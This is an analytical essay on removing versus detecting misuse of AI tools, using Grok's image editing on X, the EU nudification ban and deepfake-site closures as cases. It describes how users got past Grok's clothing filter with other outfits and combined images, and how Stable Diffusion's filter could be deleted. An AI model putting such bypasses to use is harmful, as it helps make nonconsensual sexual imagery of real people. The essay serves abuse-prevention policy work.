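# When removing a capability beats detecting its misuse in AI-enabled abuse

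## How to compare removing a capability with detecting its misuse

AI-enabled abuse is deliberate harm that people do using AI. For example, a fraudster might clone the voice of a victim's relative for a phone call, or a teenager might turn a classmate's holiday photograph into a sexual picture. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. The tools abusers use nearly always have honest users too, who are usually the great majority.

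A company that runs an AI tool open to abuse, or a regulator that oversees it, has two basic responses. Capability removal takes a function away from everyone, or from everyone in a defined group. Detection leaves the function in place and uses software or human reviewers to identify and stop abuse. Phone companies, email providers, messaging apps and classified-advertising sites all faced this choice before AI. Removal doesn't require judging anyone's intent, but honest users lose the function too. With detection, most of them keep it, but some abuse gets through. Which works better depends on a few quantities, most of which can be estimated at least roughly.

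### The steps in between

A stadium that serves every drink in plastic removes a capability from all its spectators, including the thousands who would never throw a glass bottle. Stewards who watch the stands and eject the throwers detect misuse. OpenAI took the first approach when it filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, so that the model would be bad at making them for anyone. Spam filters take the second approach, and Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in stopping it.

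Several milder measures lie between the two.

- A rate limit caps how often or how widely people can use a function, as a cash machine caps a day's withdrawals.
- Restricted access keeps a function for people who pay, register or pass some vetting. A pharmacist hands over certain medicines only against a prescription.
- A function can be off by default, like a bank card that refuses payments abroad until its holder switches them on.
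- Removal can stop at a border or a birthday. Shops refuse to sell beer to children, and consumer drones come with "geofences", virtual boundaries at which the drone halts and hovers.

Companies often mix these, as X did when it restricted image editing by its chatbot Grok.

Each measure suits some kinds of abuse and fails against others. A rate limit works against abuse that requires many requests. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in simulations that a cheat would need about 3,100 votes, and about 206,000 interactions with the site, to move one model from fifth place to first. Ordinary visitors come nowhere near those numbers, so a cap barely affects honest voters but forces the cheat to acquire many accounts. A rate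 limit is almost useless against someone who wants a single sexual image of a classmate.

Turning a function off by default works best when the potential victim controls the setting, as with a bank card, because the default then protects everyone who never needed the function. It only slightly inconveniences an abuser who can change the setting themselves.

Restricting access can shut out legitimate users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers: anonymous use of the least capable systems, registration for stronger ones, and access to the most capable only for vetted organisations. The operator logs those organisations' use and can throttle or revoke their access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which covers AI tools for computer security, accepts that heavy restriction cuts misuse significantly, but warns that it leaves independent researchers, small security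 firms and poorly funded defenders without tools that rich organisations keep.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The difficulty of picking out abusive uses depends on the base rate, the share of all uses that are abusive. If 1% of 10,000 uses of a function are abusive, a detector that catches 90% of abuse and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate uses will catch 90 of the 100 abusive uses and miss 10 (the false negatives). It will also flag 198 of the 9,900 legitimate uses (the false positives), so 90 of its 288 flags, or about 31%, will be correct.

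*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general form, which is Bayes' rule in odds. The odds that a flagged use is abusive equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the detector's catch rate divided by its false positive rate. In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 99 and the multiplier is 90/2, or 45. The resulting odds are 45 to 99, so the flagged use is still more likely to be innocent than abusive.

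The share of the same detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) reports that about 5% of accounts on one very large platform were abusive in some way before any clean-up, and says that accounts tied to child sexual abuse are likely to be orders of magnitude rarer. About 70% of the flags would be correct at a base rate of 5%, but fewer than one in 200 would be at a base rate of one in 10,000.

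Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions reaching one in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than expected. The paper advises against simply tightening the detector, which would risk missing more real attacks, and favors having human analysts sift the alerts.

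The detector's hit rate of 31% is poor, but removal's is only 1%, because removal treats all 10,000 uses as abusive. Removal would stop the 10 abusive uses that the detector missed, but it would also stop 9,702 legitimate uses that the detector would have left alone. The detector's low hit rate does limit how severely a company can act on a flag. At 31%, it is reasonable to ask the user to confirm something, but not to close the account or call the police.

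A better detection method can also raise the hit rate. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) describes promotion fraud at Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company, where one simple warning sign was right only 16% of the time. The paper's method groups accounts by the merchants who received the money instead of judging each account separately. One customer with a jailbroken phone (one with its built-in restrictions disabled by the owner) is weak evidence of fraud, but a merchant who gets 99% of a thousand payments from such phones is almost certainly part of a fraud. After the grouping, more than 91% of flags were right, and the method still found over 99% of the known fraudsters.

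The method needs a bottleneck. Organised fraudsters have to cash out, and each extra account they use to do so costs them money and often requires an identity check. Someone who makes an abusive image for private satisfaction has nothing to cash out. For AI systems, Anderljung and Hazell suggest grouping requests by user instead, since a person who repeatedly makes suspicious requests is more likely to be an abuser than a person who makes a single odd one.

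### A rule for the choice

The comparison is easier to argue about with numbers in it. The rule below is an illustration made up for that purpose, and no regulator or company is known to use it. It counts everything per use of the function:

- b is the base rate.
- h is the harm from one abusive use, in dollars.
- t is the share of abuse that the detector catches.
- f is the false positive rate, the share of legitimate uses that the detector wrongly stops.
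- d is displacement, the share of stopped abuse that succeeds elsewhere, by another tool or route.
- w is the welfare cost: what a legitimate user loses when one use disappears, after turning to the best substitute.
- c is the cost of running detection.

Under removal, all the abuse stops in this particular place, but a share d of it succeeds elsewhere and still does b·h·d of harm. Legitimate users lose (1−b)·w. Under detection, the abuse that gets past does b·h·(1−t) of harm, and the abuse that the detector catches does a further b·h·t·d after moving. Wrongly stopped users lose (1−b)·f·w, and the detector costs c. Assume that d is the same either way, subtract one total from the other, and most of this cancels. Removal does better when

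b·h·(1−t)·(1−d) + c > (1−b)·(1−f)·w

The left side is the harm from abuse that the detector would miss and that would not move elsewhere if the capability were removed, plus the cost of the detector. The right side is the loss to legitimate users whom the detector would not have affected. Abuse that both responses would stop cancels out, so it doesn't count in favor of removal. This is easy to forget when a company announces how much abuse a ban has ended.

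Suppose that 1% of uses are abusive, each does $500 of harm, the false positive rate is 2%, half of all stopped abuse succeeds elsewhere, and detection is free. If the detector catches 90% of abuse, the left side is $0.25 (0.01 × 500 × 0.1 × 0.5) and the right side is 0.97w, so removal is better only if w is below about $0.26. If the detector catches 50%, the threshold rises to about $1.29. The table gives the threshold for other values, with everything else unchanged.

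| Share of abuse caught (t) | No displacement (d = 0) | Half displaced (d = 0.5) | Nearly all displaced (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.58 | $1.29 | $0.26 |
| 90% | $0.52 | $0.26 | $0.05 |
| 99% | $0.05 | $0.03 | about half a cent |

These sums are low for a harm of $500, but they do not make abuse trivial. On the same numbers, with a 90% detector, detection beats doing nothing if a legitimate use is worth less than about $114, and removal beats doing nothing if it is worth less than about $2.53. Detection is the best of the three options when a legitimate use is worth between 26 cents and $114.

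As d nears 1, the thresholds shrink towards zero. If every abuser who loses this tool does the same harm with another, removal takes the function from honest users and protects nobody, and its only remaining benefit is the saved cost c. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the maker's control, push d towards 1. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The value of 0.5 above is an assumption, but measurements of displacement exist for deepfake sites.

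The two responses may also displace abuse to different degrees. If d1 is displacement under detection and d2 is displacement under removal, the left side becomes b·h·(1 − t + t·d1 − d2) + c. The result is very sensitive to the gap between d1 and d2. With the 90% detector and d1 still at 0.5, raising d2 to 0.6 makes removal lose even if honest users would not miss the function at all. This could happen after a public shutdown, when every abuser looks for a replacement at once and a rival is ready to supply one. Displacement could instead be higher under detection. If blocked abusers mostly open a new account and carry on, d1 might be 0.8 and d2 0.5, which raises the threshold for removal to about $1.65.

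Another difficulty with removal is that d tends to be large when w is small. A good substitute keeps w small because honest users can switch to it without much trouble, but abusers can often switch just as easily, which makes d large. Removal is most attractive when the substitute serves honest users well and abusers badly.

Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff is the closest published rule to this one. It multiplies two ratios. The Value Ratio divides the total harm of the misuses by the total value of the legitimate uses. The Targetedness Ratio divides the share of misuses that an intervention correctly picks out by the share of legitimate uses that it wrongly picks out, and adjusts for how strongly it affects each. Before that adjustment, the detector in the example scores 90/2, or 45, and removal scores 1 because it picks out everything. So if the effects on each affected use are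 alike, the detector's overall score is 45 times that of removal, whatever a legitimate use is worth. This is true even at ten cents per use, where the totals favour removal. A ratio of this kind is a good test of whether an intervention is worth having, but choosing between two that both pass requires comparing the totals.

Their qualitative conditions for restricting a capability fit the rule better. They think restriction is warranted where other interventions fall short (a low t), the harm is large (a high h), and restriction barely affects legitimate use (a low w). Their example for the balance of harm and benefit is DeepNude, an app built to undress people in photographs, where the whole purpose of restriction is to reduce the tool's value to zero.

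The rule is biased toward detection because it makes a simplifying assumption that a wrongly flagged user loses the same amount, w, as a user who loses the function under removal. That is reasonable if the detector blocks one message, but far too low if a false positive closes an account with ten years of photographs and contacts. If a wrongly flagged user loses fifty times w, then at a false positive rate of 2%, legitimate users lose as much in total under detection as under removal.

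### What people lose when a free service goes

Most of the functions at issue are free, so no price shows what they are worth to their users. Economists instead ask people how much money they would accept to go without something, which is called willingness to accept. *How much is social media worth?* (2018) explains that the researchers could not ask participants what they would pay for Facebook because they already had it for free. Instead, the researchers held real auctions in which people bid the amount they would need to be paid to give Facebook up. These were second-price auctions, in which a rival's bid sets the price, so nobody gains by misstating their own figure.

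Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. They offered people a choice between keeping a service and taking a given sum, and in some experiments they paid only those who actually gave up the service. The median user needed about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. The median sums for other services were far higher. MIT Sloan's *Calculating economic well-being in the Information Age* (2019) lists $17,530 for a year without search engines, $8,414 for a year without email and $3,648 for a year without digital maps.

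Substituting those figures for w requires care. Some of the choices were hypothetical, and the sample of about 80,000 left out people who do not use the internet. More important, the figures measure the loss from removing a whole category of product. If one search engine closed, its users would switch to another and lose a small fraction of $17,530. Removing one function from one product is usually closer to that case.

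The method now covers AI chatbots. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026, asking whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount gives a demand curve. The mean valuation was $124.50 a month and the median $11.40. Regular users valued the tools most. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks these estimates, attributes the gap between mean and median to a small number of users who get outsized value.

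The calculation stops at $500, so it treats the 12% of respondents in the March survey who refused even $500 as if they would have accepted it. Counted that way, they account for $60 of the $124.50 mean, nearly half. The mean is therefore too low, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody knows what amount they would have accepted.

Suppose, as a pure guess, that each person makes 100 chatbot requests a month. The mean valuation is then about $1.25 per request and the median about 11 cents. The threshold in the worked example was 26 cents, so removal is better if we use the median, and detection is better if we use the mean. The mean is the right one to use because w has to add up everybody's losses, so a company that bases the decision on its typical user will remove too much.

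Even a correct average can hide large losses to a few people. If a function is worth nothing in 999 of 1,000 legitimate uses and $200 in the last one, the average is 20 cents, and removal comes out ahead by about six cents a use. But the person who loses $200 each time may be someone who depends on the function, such as a patient who can no longer speak and talks through a synthetic copy of their own voice. Adding up dollars can't settle whether small gains to many people justify that loss. In practice, restricting access is often better, provided that the few people with much to lose can identify themselves without too much trouble.

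Surveys of this sort also count only what users themselves lose. Anderljung and Hazell point out that when a company withdraws a model from academics for fear of misuse, society loses some of its ability to scrutinise the model. The price a user puts on a month without the model would not include that loss.

### How AI shifts the numbers

AI makes abusive material cheap to produce, which tends to raise b. In 2023, OpenAI charged $0.002 for 750 words from its GPT-3.5 Turbo model. Five years earlier, researchers had built a much cruder system that wrote phishing messages on Twitter, tailored to each target. It worked far faster than a person and, in a small experiment, drew about as many clicks. Abusers make more attempts when each one is cheap, so the base rate rises unless honest use grows as fast. If b goes from 1% to 10% in the worked example, the threshold for removal goes from $0.26 to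 $2.83, assuming the harm per use, h, stays the same. But h may well fall, since mass production includes many feeble attempts, so b·h may rise by less than b.

Variety lowers t because it makes abusive material harder to recognize. Platforms find known child abuse images and pirated works by matching them against fingerprints of earlier copies. An AI system can make every item new, which forces platforms to rely on classifiers, programs that judge unfamiliar material by its features and make more mistakes than matching does. Some abuse has no distinguishing features. A phishing email can read exactly like a marketing email and differ only in the sender's intent. Early attempts to detect machine-written text did badly. A classifier that OpenAI released in 2023 caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If one text in ten had been machine-written, about three in four flags would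 have been wrong.

The cost c includes human review. If a person must check each of the 288 flags in the earlier example, at $5 each, detection costs about $0.14 per use, and the threshold for removal rises from $0.26 to $0.41. If software can't do the first sorting and people have to read everything, c can outweigh all the other terms.

Detectors have improved as well. Anthropic screens requests to its Claude models for dangerous misuse in two stages. A probe that takes little computing monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in a month-long trial on real traffic, which ended on January 1, 2026, the system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds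 about 1% to the computing required. In the example with a 1% base rate, a false positive rate of 0.05% would raise the share of correct flags from 31% to about 95%, enough to support much firmer action against the people flagged.

Yet the same improvement moves the threshold for removal by less than a cent, because that threshold depends mainly on the abuse that the detector misses. t is also much harder to observe than f or c. A company can count its refusals and check its computing bill, but missed abuse isn't recorded as abuse unless a victim complains. Anthropic's testers, acting as attackers, found about one high-risk vulnerability per 200,000 attempts, which is good evidence that the system is robust, but only against the attacks they thought to try. If the company in the worked example believes it catches 90% of abuse but really catches 50%, it will set its threshold for removal five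 times too low.

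## AI image editing on X and the restrictions on Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns the social network X. It has a public account there, so anyone can tag it under a post and its answer appears in the same thread. Grok gained picture editing in late December 2025, according to *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026). Users could then tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask it to put her in a bikini, and the edited picture would appear publicly in the thread.

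Many users did so, creating a large volume of nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain why a chatbot inside a social network suits this abuse so well. Abusers previously had to find a tool, get a photograph, generate the picture in private and then publish it somewhere else, but on X they could do all of this with a single public reply.

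Interest in the feature surged on December 31, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. X first responded by leaving the feature unchanged and warning users that prompting Grok for illegal content would have the same consequences as uploading it, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material).

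On January 8 or 9 (accounts differ), X limited image-making through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Some governments had already acted by then, and Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok altogether.

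### What X removed and what it filtered

X's January measures differ in what the company has to know in order to enforce them.

| Measure | What users lost | Who lost it | What X must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paywall, January 8–9 | All image-making through the Grok account | Users who don't pay | Whether the account has a subscription |
| Edit block, January 14 | Edits that put real people in revealing clothing, through the Grok account | Everyone | What each picture and request would produce |
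| Geoblock, January 14 | Images of people in bikinis, underwear and the like | Users in places where such images are illegal | The user's location, then what each request would produce |

The paywall is restricted access in a simple form. It works without any judgment about what a picture shows.

The edit block is a form of misuse detection, though Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) described xAI as disabling the ability to make such pictures. Grok went on editing photographs for subscribers, so for each edit it has to determine whether the picture shows a real person and whether the result would be revealing. Those judgments will produce false positives and false negatives. A company can remove image editing entirely by switching it off, but to remove only edits that undress someone, it has to detect them or retrain the model to be bad at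 making them.

The geoblock restricts images based on location and content. According to the statement quoted in Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), it covers "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire". *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked users everywhere from editing existing photographs to show people in revealing clothing, but blocked them from generating new images of real people in such clothing only where the law forbids it.

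The filter had gaps from the start. On January 15, the Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the edit block was not yet working, and TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that it was easy to bypass. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

Conger and colleagues reported that the restrictions also did not extend to Grok's standalone app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. An abuser who could no longer make images publicly on X could therefore switch to another product from the same company. This was a little less harmful because the app and website did not automatically post the images in the victim's thread, though the user could still post them afterwards.

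### Counting the surge

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues took these counts from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X.

The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, posted between January 1 and 7. One model identified images containing women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, and called the estimate conservative.

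The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, gave a higher estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in the eleven days from December 29 and used an AI tool to sort them. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which scales up to roughly three million images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

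Much of the gap between 41% and 65% probably comes from definitions. The Center counted men and children as well as women. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center also counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes edited photographs of real people with pictures generated from text. Some people will also have edited pictures of themselves. Neither figure is therefore a count of nonconsensual images, though both could include a very large number of them.

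On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the same sample were still accessible on X. Even where X had removed a post, the image remained available to anyone with its direct address.

### What remained in February and March

Fontana and colleagues collected their data from February 19 to March 27, 2026, after X had announced both the paywall and the edit block. X had declined their request for research access, so they used ten of their own accounts to load Grok's public replies page at random times, collecting about 20 recent conversations with each load. This gave them 2.04 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of those.

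An open-weight AI model, Qwen3.5, then checked whether the user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations. One of the researchers reviewed every flag and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person pictured and may have consented. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

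Comparing this 3% with the 65% or 41% of early January doesn't show that X eliminated over nine-tenths of the abuse. The January figures count every sexualised image, whoever asked for it and whether or not the person was real, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations with an explicit request about a real person and a picture that met it. There is also no comparable sample from before the restrictions, and Fontana and colleagues decline to say whether the abuse rose or fell.

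Most of the uncertainties in the 3% estimate would raise it. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures may contain more than their share of abuse, since X or the users may have deleted the worst pictures. If all of these conversations were abusive, the share would be about 5.8%. The researchers also checked their detector on 200 conversations, half flagged and half not, and it missed fewer than 2% of the true cases. But in the full data, unflagged conversations outnumbered flagged ones by 18 to one. A single miss among the 100 unflagged conversations in the check would therefore correspond to about 470 missed cases in the full data, enough to raise the estimate from 3% to 4%.

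The figures do support two more modest conclusions, that the number of images fell after the paywall and that the abuse persisted. The Times reported that the number fell "significantly" but gave no figure, and the later sample can't be used to calculate one because nobody outside X knows what fraction of Grok's traffic it caught. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks, usually making up a few percent of each day's image conversations and once slightly more than 6%. The sample alone contains about 41 confirmed cases a day.

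Users seem to have got past the filter partly by asking for revealing outfits other than the bikinis X had named in its announcement. Only 5.2% of the confirmed conversations involved swapping clothes for swimwear, while 54.1% involved a sexualised outfit of some kind and 60.4% involved more revealing clothes in general, with many conversations falling into several categories. In some cases the user supplied one picture of the victim and another of a costume, and asked Grok to combine them. The wording of such a request is harmless, so a filter has to check both pictures, and preferably the finished image, to detect the problem. Without the same breakdown for January, it is impossible to say how far the filter caused users to switch from bikinis to outfits such as bunny suits, but the leotards that reporters noticed in January are consistent with such a switch.

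Fontana and colleagues' work gives a fair idea of what a moderation system could do, although they did not set out to build one. Qwen3.5, which is free to download, wrongly flagged 1,117 of about 48,500 conversations it should have passed, a false positive rate of 2.3%. About 58% of its flags were right. The pictures were a hard test because X's own filter had let all of them through. X could run a similar check on each finished image before posting it, and decline to post the ones that fail. That is a reasonable response at this level of accuracy, since a user who loses a harmless edit can try again.

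Even with better software, a detector of this kind can't determine whether the person consented, because consent is not visible in a picture. It can recognise a sexualised edit of a person who seems to be real, but even three human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the person was real or the picture was intimate.

### What honest users lost, and whether the paywall sold the abuse

Many people used Grok's image tools harmlessly. Even in the worst days of the surge, about 35% of the images, or some 1.6 million in eleven days, were not sexualised by the Center's broad definition. Users who didn't pay could no longer make any images through the Grok account. They probably lost little beyond the convenience and fun of doing it in the thread, since they could still make the same edits in Grok's own app and on its website.

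X could have gone further and switched off image editing for everyone. With a base rate of 3% and the other values from the earlier worked example, including its 90% detector, removal beats detection if a harmless edit is worth less than about 79 cents. If half of the Times's 41% were nonconsensual, the base rate during the surge was around 20%, and the threshold rises to about $6.40. Few people would pay that much for one edit when other tools can do it. These numbers make a temporary shutdown in the first week of January easy to justify, though a permanent one is debatable. The case for a temporary shutdown is stronger still because X had no 90% detector in place at the time.

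The edit block removed a much narrower capability. Legitimate reasons to put a real person in revealing clothes are mostly limited to people editing their own pictures, or perhaps a shop with a model's permission. Of the 1,526 confirmed requests that got past the filter, 96% presented the person in the picture as someone other than the requester. This doesn't prove that consent was missing, but it suggests a base rate of misuse far above the 3% for image-making as a whole. At such a rate, refusing all edits of this kind does little harm to honest users. These edits are difficult to recognise, so the quality of the filter matters more than the principle of refusing them.

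The paywall attracted the strongest criticism. Engadget objected that it turned the abuse into a premium feature. Lefkowitz (2026), in an audit of 43 incidents summarised by Fontana and colleagues, similarly argued that the paid tier made money from the feature without addressing the risk. The criticism is right about intent, because a fee selects for people who most want the function, and someone determined to humiliate a former partner may want it more than someone editing a photo for fun. For the five or six days before the edit block, X charged for access to a tool that it knew people were using for this kind of abuse.

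But the objection doesn't account for the effect on volume. Many people who joined in the craze presumably wouldn't pay to continue, and every picture they didn't make spared someone. A fee also creates the kind of bottleneck that helped catch fraudsters at Grab, because each new account costs money and each payment leaves a record. Those records would have been useful here because a small share of users made many of the requests. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, of whom 170 made more than one request and accounted for 56.2% of the total. The nine most active accounted for 20.3%, about 34 cases each. The true concentration may be higher, because a sample will miss many of a user's other requests.

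Suspending nine accounts early would have prevented up to a fifth of the abuse in the sample, if their owners had not returned under other names. X had threatened such suspensions in its first response. Yet nine users reached these totals weeks later, even in partial data, which suggests that X made little use of the advantage the paywall gave it. The best defence of the paywall depends on X suspending abusive accounts, and if it doesn't, the critics are mostly right.

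### Two features withdrawn within days

In the summer of 2026, two larger companies faced smaller versions of the same problem and reacted faster.

Google added its Nano Banana image generator to Google Earth on a Thursday and pulled it the next day. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, users had already produced fakes of an Iranian nuclear plant, of refugees at the American border and of a bomb crater next to a Gaza hospital. Detecting misuse would have been difficult, because a picture of a crater beside a hospital may be an illustration or war propaganda, depending on the caption someone later adds on another site. Removing the feature caused almost no disruption, since nobody had come to rely on it after one day. It probably didn't stop many determined forgers, who have other image generators, but Google no longer offered them a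 map of the real world as a starting point.

Meta's withdrawal was narrower than it appeared. In July the company launched Muse Image, an image generator. Users could make AI pictures of other people by @-mentioning any public Instagram account, and the generator would use it as source material. Meta turned this on by default for all public accounts. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, urged people to opt out. On July 10, three days after the launch, Meta removed the @-mention function and said it had "missed the mark".

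The Next Web describes this as removing the tool. Straight Arrow's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* is more precise: Meta removed only the tagging. Muse Image remained available, as did the option to "remix" other users' content, which is on unless the account holder switches it off. Meta also did not delete the pictures that people had already made by tagging. Clara Fulks, a digital literacy consultant quoted in the article, thought the retraction had drawn attention away from what remained.

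Meta could have kept the tagging function but left it off by default, since the account holder was the person at risk and controlled the setting. Users who wanted strangers to make pictures of them could have switched it on. Meta instead turned it on by default and then had to remove it for everyone, including willing users.

Both companies acted before using the feature had become a habit. X took more than a week from the start of the surge to impose its first restriction, and Grok posted over four million images in the meantime. Removing a function early does about as little harm to honest users as removal ever will, because they haven't yet come to rely on it. This is true however well detectors work.

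### The EU ban on "nudification" tools

After the Grok case, the European Union added a ban to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

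Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who steered the measure, called it "an outright ban" in European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is accurate for a site whose purpose is to undress people without their consent. The provider may not offer it in the EU, however good its filters are. (A tool meant for intimate images can remain legal if it reliably collects and documents the consent of the people shown.)

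For a general image generator or chatbot the test is different. The ban applies only if two conditions are both met:

- Such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A general tool is therefore exempt if it has adequate safeguards. The regulation's introductory text lists measures that could count, including refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, abuse detection, limits on use, and cleaning the training data. Providers may choose among these measures. Cleaning the training data is a way to remove the capability from the model, as OpenAI tried to do with DALL-E 2. The law requires providers of general tools to prevent misuse effectively, which usually involves detection.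 They must remove the capability only if they can't make their safeguards good enough.

The required level of effectiveness remains vague. The binding article refers to reliable prevention, and the introductory text accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, but neither specifies a catch rate. A standard tied to the state of the art will at least rise as detectors improve, so a filter that passes in 2026 may fail two years later.

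The ban also doesn't cover everything in the scandal that prompted it. It excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible, which seems to leave out many of January's bikini edits. The rule that X announced on January 14 goes further than the law on this point. The EU's narrower definition protects swimwear shops and virtual fitting rooms, but leaves some humiliating pictures to other laws.

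Before the law passed, the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model is now responsible for the result as if it were a new system. The original maker's liability is less clear if the safeguards are as easy to remove as they were in early Stable Diffusion, because a court might well not regard deleting a few lines of code as a "significant technical modification".

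A comparable Minnesota law took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued to overturn it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company argues that the law restricts speech based on its content and is so broad that it in effect blocks lawful images along with abusive ones. The court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, and the free-speech question is still open.

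In the EU, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever applies. On the first day of the ban, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Pressuring app stores and search engines is useful because there are few of them and regulators can locate them.

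The EU's Digital Services Act already covered part of the problem, since it requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. The Commission opened an investigation in early 2026 and had not concluded it by December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another prohibition or more vigorous use of its existing rules.

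The first day of the ban gave some reason to ask her question. Researchers at Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, checked the ten leading nudification sites on behalf of Green members of the European Parliament. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine were still accessible. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be gone. Together the sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU.

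## Deepfake sites and model libraries after closures and bans

If the EU ban had closed all ten of the leading nudification sites on its first day, some of their users would have given up and others would have found replacements. The worked example assumed an even split. Better evidence comes from the closure of a large deepfake site, a ban at a library of AI models, and an attempt to train an image generator without pornography. (A deepfake is a realistic AI-made fake of a real person.)

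### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes. It accepted only fakes of celebrities, and some users sold custom videos. The site grew out of Reddit's 2018 ban on its r/deepfakes forum and launched about a week later.

On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-made imagery, and requires platforms to remove it when victims report it. Within a week of the vote, MrDeepfakes shut down, announcing that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the law.

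The site had almost no honest users, so closing it was worthwhile if it prevented any abuse. To find out whether it did, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked at three other places where people share such material. One was the Adult Requests board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where users ask strangers to make sexual images. The other two were pornography sites, called Website A and Website B in the paper to avoid sending them visitors.

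A simple before-and-after count would have been misleading, because traffic to pornography sites rises and falls for many reasons. They therefore used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the event:

1. Count the new posts each week in the site's deepfake section. The counts ran for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, and 23 of those weeks followed the vote. On Websites A and B, also count newly active contributors, meaning people who had posted nothing for two months.
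2. Take the same site's other pornographic sections, which the law and the closure should barely affect.
3. Find the weighted average of those sections that best matches the deepfake section's ups and downs before the vote.
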